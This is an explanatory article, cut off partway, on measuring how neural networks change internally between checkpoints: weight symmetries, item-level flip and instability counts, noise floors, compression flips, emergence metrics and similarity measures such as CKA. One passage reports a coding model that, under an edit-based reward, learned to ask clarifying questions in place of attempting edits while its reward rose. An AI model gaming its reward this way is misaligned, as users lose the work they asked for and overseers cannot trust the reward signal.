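# Measuring Internal Structural Change in Learning Systems Beyond Aggregate Performance

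## What an average score records and what it leaves out

A learning system is a model whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most such systems today are neural networks, and developers track them mainly by a score, such as the share of test questions answered correctly or the average size of the errors. But training can reorganise a network internally without changing its score, and the score can fall even when most of the network is unchanged. Researchers who study internal structural change look for ways to measure changes that the score does not show. They disagree about what to measure, partly because they disagree about what "structure" means in a network.

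### Networks, training and checkpoints

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed activation function to produce its activation. A common choice of function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The pattern of activations across a layer is that layer's representation of the input. Researchers usually record these representations as a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit. Activations vary with the input even though the weights stay fixed until the network is trained further.

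*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, lists three things that training needs: a distribution of input–output pairs, a loss function and a class of candidate functions. The loss function measures how far an output is from the desired one. Starting from random weights, the training program computes the average loss over a batch of examples, works out which direction to move each weight to lower that loss, and moves all the weights a small step that way. It repeats this, often for many thousands of steps. The procedure does not dictate how the network should organise itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that people specify "how models learn, but not what they learn".

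Developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, or on rewards derived from people's ratings, to give the model particular skills or ways of responding. At any point, the developer can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. In practice, researchers study change over time by comparing checkpoints.

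### Trained once, updated in batches, or always learning

Some systems are trained once and never change again. Others get new weights in batches, each time the developer gathers data, trains and tests a new checkpoint, and replaces the old one. A continual learner in the strict sense keeps changing while people use it. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) judges whether a model has learned by whether the change persists. Under this test, a model has learned if it writes what it found back into its weights or another lasting store, but not if it only searches longer for an answer and then returns to the same state as before.

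Almost all language models deployed in late 2026 belong to the batch group. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual cycle as collecting feedback, fine-tuning a new version, evaluating it and deploying it, with no learning from users in between. When a chatbot seems to remember someone, it is reading from stored notes and its weights have not changed, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news publication Transformer. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that research on continual learning also largely treats the problem as one of managing context, meaning the text that a fixed model receives with each request.

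Batch updates can be frequent, though. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the code-editor company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on its users' reactions. Each cycle gathers billions of tokens of interaction, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and saves a checkpoint that is tested before release. A cycle takes about five hours. This is the company's own account, and the process is still batch updating. Cursor had earlier used the approach for its autocomplete model, and said then that most other providers release a named model every few months.

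Learning between releases remains a research topic. Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026) observe in *Language Models Need Sleep* that existing models cannot continually transfer what they pick up in context to their long-term parameters. They propose a "sleep" phase in which the model takes no input, distils recent information into newly opened parameters and then trains on examples it generates itself. Google publicised the method in October 2026, but Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats it as a design that may ship one day and describes the knowledge in Google's current models as frozen at a cutoff.

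Developers also have a practical reason to leave released weights alone. A released checkpoint accumulates benchmark reports, adversarial reviews and integration tests, and *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that each of these refers to one exact set of weights. If the weights change, the documents describe a model that is no longer in service. A trustworthy measure of how much an update had altered a model would be worth having even if it only helped developers decide how much of the testing to repeat.

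### Many states, one number

Developers mostly have aggregate metrics, each of which averages performance over many examples into one number. Common ones are accuracy, average loss, and perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. Averages take little compute, are easy to compare, and reduce the effect of chance results on single examples.

An average score records how many questions a model answers correctly, but not which ones. If a checkpoint answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly, its accuracy is 90%, and more than 10^139 different sets of 100 wrong answers would give the same score. After an update, the model could fail 100 questions it previously answered correctly, answer correctly all 100 it previously failed, and still score 90%.

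Cursor trained its Composer model with a reward that depended partly on the edits the model made to users' code. The model incurred no penalty for code it did not write, so training pushed it to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor report that editing rates fall steeply if nobody intervenes. They noticed the shift through monitoring and changed the reward. The reward itself was a poor place to look for the problem because training was increasing it.

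A count of edits exposed that problem without anyone having to look inside the model. But two networks can produce the same output for every input and still differ inside. This is easiest to show in networks without activation functions, where each layer only multiplies by a matrix. Such a network with one hidden layer computes y = W₂W₁x. If we replace W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the product is unchanged because Q⁻¹Q cancels. The hidden activations, however, change from W₁x to QW₁x, and unless Q is a pure rotation or reflection, inputs that used to produce similar activations may now produce quite different ones. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) uses this argument to show that networks performing the same task can have widely different similarity structure in their hidden layers. It also shows that networks trained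 on the same data from small random weights end up with the same similarity structure, because this training finds the solution with the smallest weights.

Experiments on ordinary nonlinear networks also suggest that internal structure varies within limits. *Convergent Learning* (2015) compared networks with the same architecture and similar performance that had started from different random weights. They shared a core of features, but some rarer features appeared in one network and not in another. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) found that image classifiers with very different weights represented the same pictures in nearly the same way, up to a rotation or reflection. Both experiments are old and compare separately trained networks rather than successive checkpoints of one network, but they suggest that training produces only a small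 part of the internal variation that is mathematically possible.

### Why the weights are a poor guide

An obvious remedy is to compare the weights directly. A network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and one output is enough to show what goes wrong. Let Network A compute

f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) + 4·ReLU(−2x).

Its incoming weights are 1 and −2, and its outgoing weights are 3 and 4. Now swap the two units, so that the one with incoming weight −2 comes first. Then multiply that unit's incoming weight by 2 and its outgoing weight by 1/2. The result is Network B:

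f(x) = 2·ReLU(−4x) + 3·ReLU(x).

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | 1, −2 | −4, 1 |
| Outgoing weights | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Activations for x = 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Output for x = 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Activations for x = −1 | 0, 2 | 4, 0 |
| Output for x = −1 | 8 | 8 |

All four weights and the activations differ, but the outputs are the same for every x. The swap does not change the output because addition does not depend on order. The rescaling does not change it either, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, so doubling on the way in and halving on the way out cancel. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) uses this property of ReLU to explain why weights are ambiguous when one compares networks.

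Weight distance is badly misleading in this case. With each network written as a list of four weights, the straight-line distance between A and B is √36, or 6. The distance from A to a network whose weights are all zero, and which therefore always outputs 0, is √30, or about 5.5. By this measure, the all-zero network is more similar to A than B is, even though B is exactly equivalent to A. With a scaling factor of 1,000 instead of 2, the distance between the two equivalent networks would be about 2,000.

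The same moves exist in networks of realistic size. For one hidden layer, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives their general form, which is to reorder the units in any way, or to multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α and its outgoing weights by 1/α. A layer of d units has d! orderings (3,628,800 for ten units) and d independent scaling factors, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026). Reordering works with any activation function. Rescaling needs one that, like ReLU, multiplies its output by α when its input is multiplied by α, so it fails for the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh functions found in older networks. There may be other equivalences, since *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) notes that nobody knew when reordering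 and rescaling were the only ones.

How much this matters depends on which networks are being compared. Each training step changes the weights only slightly, so neighbouring checkpoints of one run are unlikely to differ by a large reordering of units, but networks trained from different starting points almost certainly will. Rescaling is harder to rule out because it can build up gradually.

*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) makes the general point that a quantity that changes when the function does not is a property of the particular weights, not of what the network has learned. If T is a transformation of the weights w that leaves every output unchanged, a measure φ is invariant under T when φ(T(w)) = φ(w). Anyone who proposes a measure of structural change therefore has to state which transformations it ignores. A measure that ignores too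 few will count a relabelling of units as a large structural change, while one that ignores too many will miss real reorganisation. In the extreme case, a measure that ignores everything except the outputs is a behavioural test.

### Telling the changes apart

Learning is a lasting change from experience that makes a system better at something. Forgetting is the loss of something it could do before. Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss caused by training on new material, which disturbs the weights that older abilities relied on. Hou and colleagues cite experiments on language models by Luo and co-workers in which domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as fine-tuning went on, more severely in larger models within a range of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They also cite Zheng and co-workers, who found that part of such measured decline is "spurious forgetting", in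 which the model keeps the knowledge and loses only its alignment to the task. This loss is recoverable, and the score drops much further than the underlying knowledge does.

Representational drift is a lasting change in how a network represents a task while its performance on that task stays the same. Writers on continual learning also use "drift" more loosely, for any movement away from earlier behaviour. Loss of plasticity is a decline in the ability to learn new things, and it can begin while the network still performs well on everything it has already learned.

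Degradation is a lasting change that leaves a system worse at something its users still need, now or in later training. Identifying it therefore requires a judgement about what users need as well as a measurement. A model that forgets last year's prices while learning this year's has not degraded if its users need only current prices. A model that loses its plasticity has degraded if anyone intends to keep training it, but perhaps not otherwise.

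To sort a change into one of these kinds, a researcher has to decide what counts as the structure that may have changed. It could be behaviour, recorded item by item rather than averaged. It could be the geometry of the representations, meaning which inputs a layer places close together and which far apart. Researchers who study mechanisms look for features (directions in activation space that respond to an identifiable property of the input) and circuits (connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation). Others study the loss around the current weights to see how many nearby settings would do almost as well. Some care most about the capacity to learn, which can be observed only when training resumes. Many researchers work with more than one of these.

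## The view that finer behavioural tests are enough

The argument for relying on behavioural tests is that a model can harm people only through its outputs, whether those are text, labels or actions. A rearrangement of hidden units that never affects an output cannot hurt anyone. An average score can hide a harmful change, but the developer has the individual answers and can break the average down. Behavioural tests also work on models that a tester can reach only through a company's interface, and their results are easy to act on, since a developer who learns that an update broke 60 answers can read them.

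### Counting what moved

Suppose a developer runs the same test items on the old checkpoint and the new one. Item gains are the share of items that are newly right, and item losses are the share that are newly wrong. Then:

net change = gains − losses

instability = gains + losses

Take 1,000 items, with accuracy at 80% both before and after the update:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
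| Right before | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Net change is zero and instability is 12%. The two accuracy figures alone are consistent with any instability from 0 to 40%. It would be 40% if all 200 wrong answers had become right and 200 right answers had become wrong.

If the tester runs each item several times, the item's score is the share of runs that were right, and its change δ can be any number between −1 and 1. Net change is the average of δ, and instability is the average of |δ|. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) asks when a test result justifies a claim about cases outside the test, a property the paper calls projectibility. The paper separates net change and instability from worst-tail loss, which is the average drop among the worst-affected items, usually the worst tenth. In the example above, 60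 of the worst 100 items fell from right to wrong, so the worst-tail loss is 60%.

None of these measures detects a failure that was present from the start and hasn't changed. Reynolds constructs a case in which ten items out of 100 carry a serious expected loss at both points being compared. No item's expected loss changes, so every change measure is zero, as it would be for an unchanged model with no serious failures. A developer therefore needs to know which failures exist as well as what has changed.

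Reynolds summarises 32 comparisons, covering eight models on four benchmarks, to show that gains and losses cancel in practice. The median absolute net change was .0068 and the median instability was .0678, about ten times as large. The data come from *The Illusion of Robustness* by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), who put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. The comparisons therefore measure the effect of adding irrelevant text to the prompt, not of updating the model. They also share questions and related models, so they amount to one dataset rather than 32 replications.

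### How much of the movement is noise

Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so one checkpoint can answer the same question differently on two runs. If an unchanged model answers a question correctly with probability p, exactly one of two runs will be right with probability 2p(1−p), which is 18% for p = 0.9 and 50% for p = 0.5. Suppose the model always gets 680 of the 1,000 items right, always gets 80 wrong and gets each of the other 240 right half the time. Its expected accuracy is 80%, and a second run would on average produce 60 new right answers and 60 new wrong ones, so running an unchanged checkpoint twice could account for the entire 12%.

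This figure shrinks as the runs are repeated. With 20 runs before and 20 after, the same unchanged model would show an instability of about 3%. It never reaches zero with a finite number of runs, because taking absolute values stops random rises and falls from cancelling, so testers have to estimate what remains. Zhang and colleagues ran each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it (twice for each of ten texts). They then built 1,000 synthetic experiments in which both the before and after runs came from those without added text, and subtracted the average instability of these experiments, the noise floor, from the observed value. For OpenAI's gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, the observed instability was 4.6 percentage points and the noise floor 2.2.

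The .0678 in Reynolds appears to be the uncorrected median. The corrected values that Zhang and colleagues report have a median of about .04. Roughly two-fifths of the .0678 was therefore noise, but the corrected median is still about six times the median net change.

Worst-tail loss can be overstated because the items that look worst in a noisy measurement are partly there by chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore also picked the worst tenth with half the runs and measured the drop with the other half. This reduced the estimated worst-tail loss on MMLU-Pro from 20.6% to 12.0% for gpt-5.5, but only from 56.5% to 51.8% for Mistral-Large-3. The item-level changes were largely reproducible within each model, with an average correlation of 0.73 between halves on MMLU-Pro, but the correlation between different models was zero. Testers therefore cannot draw up one list of fragile questions and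 reuse it for every model.

A restart, a different inference engine or a different batch of requests can add noise, as sampling does. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision models, Blagojevich and Sunderland count only the flips beyond those that these changes produce.

For tracking updates, the most useful result here is a comparison of checkpoints before and after post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B scored 72.5% on the MMLU exam benchmark before post-training and 73.8% after it, while its instability under irrelevant text rose from 3.7% to 6.3% and its worst-tail loss from 13.7% to 21.3%. They read the probability of the correct option directly from these open models, so sampling noise does not affect the results. A purely behavioural test therefore detected a change that was barely visible in accuracy. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026)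 are more reassuring in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They argue that models tend to respond consistently to reworded prompts when they have mastered the task, so they are reliable on tasks that have become easy for them. The two findings are compatible, because rewording and irrelevant text are different disturbances, but the Qwen result is a reason not to infer stability from a rising score.

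### Models that tie on the test and part under stress

The idea that models with equal scores can behave differently is older than current language models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training set but is not used in training.

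D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with an epidemic. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. Early data can reveal only that difference. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives 0.2, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 5. Both fit the early data, but under the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 15% in the second. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, some equally good fits predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

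In their main experiments, they did the same with neural networks, training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection and changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Pairs of these networks disagreed on 16.0% of the ordinary images and on 50.9% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings. Pairs of a larger classifier with far more pretraining disagreed less, but their disagreement rate also rose, from 6.4% on the ordinary images to 25.3% on ObjectNet.

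D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. All 100 versions scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on this task. But the correlation between a version's gender associations for jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Stress tests examine behaviour more finely by scoring subgroups separately, moving the whole test to new conditions, or altering one input and checking whether the output changes when it should not. Scores for small subgroups are noisy, though. Across ten retrained copies of a model that classifies skin conditions, accuracy varied more within some skin types than it did overall. D'Amour and colleagues found that sampling noise could explain most of this extra variation, with skin type IV a possible exception.

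The average score on a stress test can also hide failures. Models that are more accurate on ordinary data are usually more accurate on shifted data too, which many researchers took as a sign that models rarely rely on misleading correlations. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that this pattern can come from pooling unlike examples. They searched the shifted test sets for coherent subsets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse, and some of those they found made up more than half of the shifted set.

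These experiments compare separately trained models, not successive versions of one model. An update starts from the old weights, so the new version is likely to differ less from the old one than two separately trained models differ from each other. Still, equal scores for two checkpoints on the usual test are weak evidence that they will perform equally well under untested conditions.

### Answers that flip after compression

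Compression offers a cleaner comparison, because both models come from the same weights. Quantization, the most common method, stores the numbers in a network with fewer bits. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) applied six quantization schemes to Llama 2 and Yi chat models and compared them with the 16-bit originals on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by 0 to 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The paper calls these changes flips, and they are the instability defined above. They exclude changes from one wrong option to another, which would have added 20 to 40% to the count on multiple-choice tasks. Only one scheme, which kept the weights at 8 bits and the activations at 16, left almost all answers unchanged.

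Dutta and colleagues explain the near balance of gains and losses by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's top two options. Compression adds small errors to these probabilities, which can change an answer only when the margin is narrow, and wrong answers tend to have narrow margins. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU, the average margin was 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones, and 4-bit compression changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. A wrong answer on a four-option question can change to any of three other options, only one of which is right, but enough change to the right one to offset most of the losses.

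Whether flips matter to users is harder to establish. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models' replies to 80 two-turn conversations. The large Llama 2 model scored 7.43 out of 10 uncompressed, and its compressed versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. Smaller models showed no consistent decline. Some scored higher when compressed, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in the grading. They present flips only as a warning that two models differ, and that difference may or may not lead to worse output.

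A compressed model is supposed to imitate the original, so every flip departs from that goal, whereas further training is supposed to change the model. An update that fixes 100 of 1,000 answers and breaks none has an instability of 10%, but it is an improvement. For updates, gains and losses therefore have to be counted separately.

Later work looks at the probabilities behind the answers. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) studies 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models and relates the flip rate to total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) found that 4-bit compression of a model that answers questions about images flipped only 265 of 9,000 answers, but the underlying yes/no scores could still shift towards those the model produces when it receives averaged image data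 instead of the picture. This supports the behavioural view, since output probabilities are still outputs. However, when Saha and colleagues tried to use such shifts to choose, question by question, which weights to keep at higher precision, their method failed to beat both of their shuffled controls.

### Sudden jumps from the choice of metric

A behavioural measure can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric might produce many of these jumps. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, independently, and a test gives credit only if all ten tokens of the answer are right. The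 score is then p¹⁰:

| Chance of each token being right | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fully right answer | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 1.0 |

The top row rises evenly, but the bottom row stays near zero and then rises sharply. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that with only a few models along the curve, this sharp rise looks like a sudden jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises evidence from Schaeffer and co-workers that accuracy and exact-match scores jump with scale while token-level probabilities improve smoothly.

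They also searched BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, for jumps. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), their criterion for emergence was a gap between the best and worst scores of 100 times the median difference. Most BIG-Bench metrics showed no emergence by this standard. The researchers also induced apparent emergence in image networks through the design of the experiment. The survey calls the criterion debatable and argues that several tasks, including modular arithmetic, do not fit the explanation.

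Smooth metrics can also mislead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option. On four-option questions where each option is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A scores 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model scores twice as well, although neither can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The paper argues that some abilities appear only once pretraining loss falls below a threshold, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes its conclusion that continuous metrics do not remove this tipping point.

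This debate concerns models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to successive checkpoints. Without checking the token probabilities, researchers cannot treat a jump in an exact-match score as evidence of a sudden reorganisation inside the network. A smooth curve does not rule out such a reorganisation either.

### What behavioural tests leave open

Test results cover only the inputs tried, however finely a tester divides them. Reynolds connects this to a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but also the hypothesis that emeralds are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Similarly, two accounts of what a model has learned can predict the same result on every test item but different results on the next request. More items of the same kind may not distinguish between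 them, so the tester has to vary the conditions that might matter, which requires guessing what those are.

The other gap is that behavioural tests of a checkpoint, even if they cover every possible input, do not directly measure how it will respond to further training. In Network A from the previous section, the second hidden unit has an incoming weight of −2 and an outgoing weight of 4. Changing these to −8 and 1 leaves every output the same, so no test of outputs can tell the two versions apart. Both output 8 for the input −1. After one training step on that input, with a target of 7, half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01, the original outputs 7.80 and the rescaled version outputs 7.35. The rescaled version's output changes more than three times as much because the size of a training step depends on the individual weights and not only on their product.

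Defenders of behavioural testing can reply that researchers measure trainability by testing behaviour too. They copy the checkpoint, train the copy and test the result. This uses compute and covers only the training they tried.

Defenders of this view can also concede both gaps and ask how an internal measure would help. Let B be all the behavioural results in hand, M an internal measurement and Y some behaviour that nobody has tested yet. They would count M as useful only if P(Y | B, M) differs from P(Y | B), that is, if adding M to the behavioural results improves the prediction of Y. B should include item-level changes, stress tests and output probabilities, because improving on predictions from average accuracy alone would be too easy. A claim that some internal signal gives early warning of a failure has to pass the same test. This standard allows internal measures, but under it a large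 change inside a network is not a finding about risk until someone has used it to predict an output.

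## The view that structure is the geometry of representations

Many researchers take a layer's structure to be the way it arranges its inputs. If a layer gives two photographs of dogs almost the same activations and a photograph of a truck very different ones, later layers receive the dogs as nearby points and the truck as a distant one. Renumbering the units does not change this arrangement, but an update that moves the trucks in among the dogs does, even if the final layers still produce the right labels.

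### From activations to a score

The calculation starts with a layer's representation matrix X. Take a layer with two units and four inputs, whose activations are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The researcher first subtracts each unit's average over the inputs, which is zero here, and then computes a similarity for every pair of inputs. A common choice is the dot product: multiply the two inputs' rows of X unit by unit and add up the results. Together, the dot products form the table XXᵀ:

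| | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A positive entry means that two inputs lie in similar directions from the average, a negative entry that they lie in opposing directions, and a zero that they lie at right angles. The size of the table depends only on the number of inputs, so researchers can compare layers with different numbers of units. They show the same inputs to two checkpoints, build a table for each, and score how well the tables agree.

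Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses a correlation for this last step. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) defines it as the Pearson correlation between the corresponding entries of the two tables. The tables often hold distances instead of dot products, and the choice of measure affects which changes RSA ignores. With straight-line distances, the score stays the same if someone rotates or reflects the whole arrangement, reorders the units, or multiplies every activation by the same number. With correlations between activation patterns, a rotation can change the score, as Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) note in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*.

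Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) works with the dot-product tables. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. For centred matrices X and Y recorded on the same inputs,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator equals what one gets by multiplying each entry of one table by the matching entry of the other and adding up the products. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. CKA ignores rotations, reflections, reorderings and uniform changes of scale. Some versions replace the dot product with exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs, and a small σ makes the score depend mostly on close neighbours.

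Orthogonal Procrustes distance compares two representations directly, without a table. The researcher rotates or reflects one representation to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measures the distance that remains. If both matrices are centred and have a norm of 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖\*, where ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the amounts by which it stretches along its main directions). The squared distance ranges from 0 to 2 and is unaffected by the same changes as CKA.

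Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in each representation such that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until none are left. The score is usually the average correlation. An invertible linear transformation of either representation, even one that stretches a single axis, leaves the score unchanged. Two common variants reduce the influence of minor directions. SVCCA drops them before the analysis, and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations.

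### A stretched axis and a deleted one

Suppose an update triples the activations of the first unit, so that the four inputs now lie at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The layer has lost no information, since the next layer can divide by 3. XᵀX has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 18 and 2, and YᵀX has 6 and 2, with zeros elsewhere. Therefore

CKA = (6² + 2²) / (√(2² + 2²) · √(18² + 2²)) = 40 / 51.2 ≈ 0.78.

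Now suppose the old layer placed the inputs at (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and an update sets the second unit to zero for every input. The last two inputs both land on (0, 0), and no later layer can tell them apart. XᵀX has 200 and 2 on its diagonal, while YᵀX and YᵀY keep only the 200:

CKA = 200² / (√(200² + 2²) · 200) ≈ 0.99995.

The harmless stretch costs more than a fifth of the score, and the loss of an entire feature is invisible at three decimal places. The other measures give different answers on the same data:

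| Measure | Axis stretched by 3 | Small axis deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (1 = same) | 0.78 | 0.99995 |
| RSA on straight-line distances (1 = same) | 0.32 | 0.996 |
| Average canonical correlation over the old layer's two directions (1 = same) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 = same) | 0.21 | 0.0099 |

Kornblith and colleagues' algebra explains the pattern. A layer's activations vary along perpendicular directions called principal components, much more along some than others. CCA compares the components of two layers with equal weight, while linear CKA weights each comparison by the product of the two components' variances. The deleted unit had 1% of the layer's variance (2 out of 202), and because variance enters twice, its weight in CKA was about 0.01%. That weight would have been the same even if the next layer had multiplied the unit by 1,000 or the whole answer had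 depended on its sign, because CKA doesn't measure how later layers use a direction.

The stretch is an example of unit-by-unit rescaling, which leaves a ReLU network's outputs unchanged when the next layer compensates. CKA is invariant to reordering units but not to this rescaling. Adding that invariance would not solve the problem, because a measure invariant to both rotations and the rescaling of single units must be invariant to every invertible linear transformation, as Kornblith and colleagues point out. Such a measure would have the same invariances as CCA.

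They give several reasons why a measure should not ignore all invertible transformations. When a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, an invertible transformation can generally turn any arrangement into any other, so a measure that ignores such transformations gives every pair of layers the same score. Training also depends on scale. In linear networks, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks that start from different random weights also end up with similar large components, which suggests that the sizes of the components carry information about what the network has learned.

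Their main test matched layers across ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer, they checked how often the most similar layer in another network was at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 11.1% with PWCCA, and between 1.4% and 15.1% with the versions of plain CCA and SVCCA. The gap was much smaller for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, where every measure did reasonably well. Matching layers is also easier than tracking updates, because layers at different depths do quite different things.

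### Following one layer through training

To track a layer, a researcher runs the same reference inputs through every checkpoint and compares the layer's representations between every pair of checkpoints. Comparing T checkpoints gives a T × T matrix of scores. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) uses linear CKA to study how hidden layers change when a network forgets, and *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) uses it to study how they change during training. Comparing only neighbouring checkpoints would take less computation, but it can miss a steady drift because CKA hardly responds to small changes.

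*AttnDiff* (2026), a study of how to recognise models derived from one another, gives the bound 1 − CKA ≤ 2ε², where ε is the change in the centred similarity table as a fraction of its original size. The study computed these tables from attention patterns instead of ordinary activations. In one merged version of Llama 2, ε was 5.6%, but CKA fell only to 0.9992. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives a similar result and explains that first-order effects cancel in the ratio. The bound also means that a CKA of 0.98 requires a change of at least 10% in the table, so even small departures from 1 deserve attention.

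Suppose each of ten successive updates gives a CKA of 0.9999 with the checkpoint before it. The CKA between the first checkpoint and the last is about 0.99 if all ten changes go in the same direction, and about 0.999 if they go in unrelated directions. The full matrix of pairwise CKA scores distinguishes the two cases, even though the scores between neighbouring checkpoints are identical.

The comparison can detect changes only in the kinds of input it includes, so without legal documents among the reference inputs, the scores will not show that an update has rearranged the representations of legal documents. A developer who cares about both old and new tasks therefore needs inputs from each, and it is sensible to score them separately so that a larger group does not hide changes in the other. The scores also depend on the number of inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational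 similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models stabilised with 10,000 images, ten from each ImageNet class, while a version that emphasised close neighbours needed 30,000. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes a way to compute CKA in small batches when the activations do not fit in memory.

A frozen checkpoint gives the same activations every time it processes the same text, apart from small numerical differences, so the sampling noise that complicates behavioural tests mostly disappears. Training is still random, though. A developer can estimate a noise floor by training several copies of the old checkpoint on the old kind of data for as many steps as the new update, changing only the random seed, and scoring each copy against the original. The new update has reorganised the layer more than ordinary training does only if its score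 falls outside the range of the copies' scores. These extra runs are expensive for a large model.

### Tests against what the network can do

Experiments are needed to tell whether any of these distances corresponds to a difference in ability. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and stay small for changes that do not (specificity).

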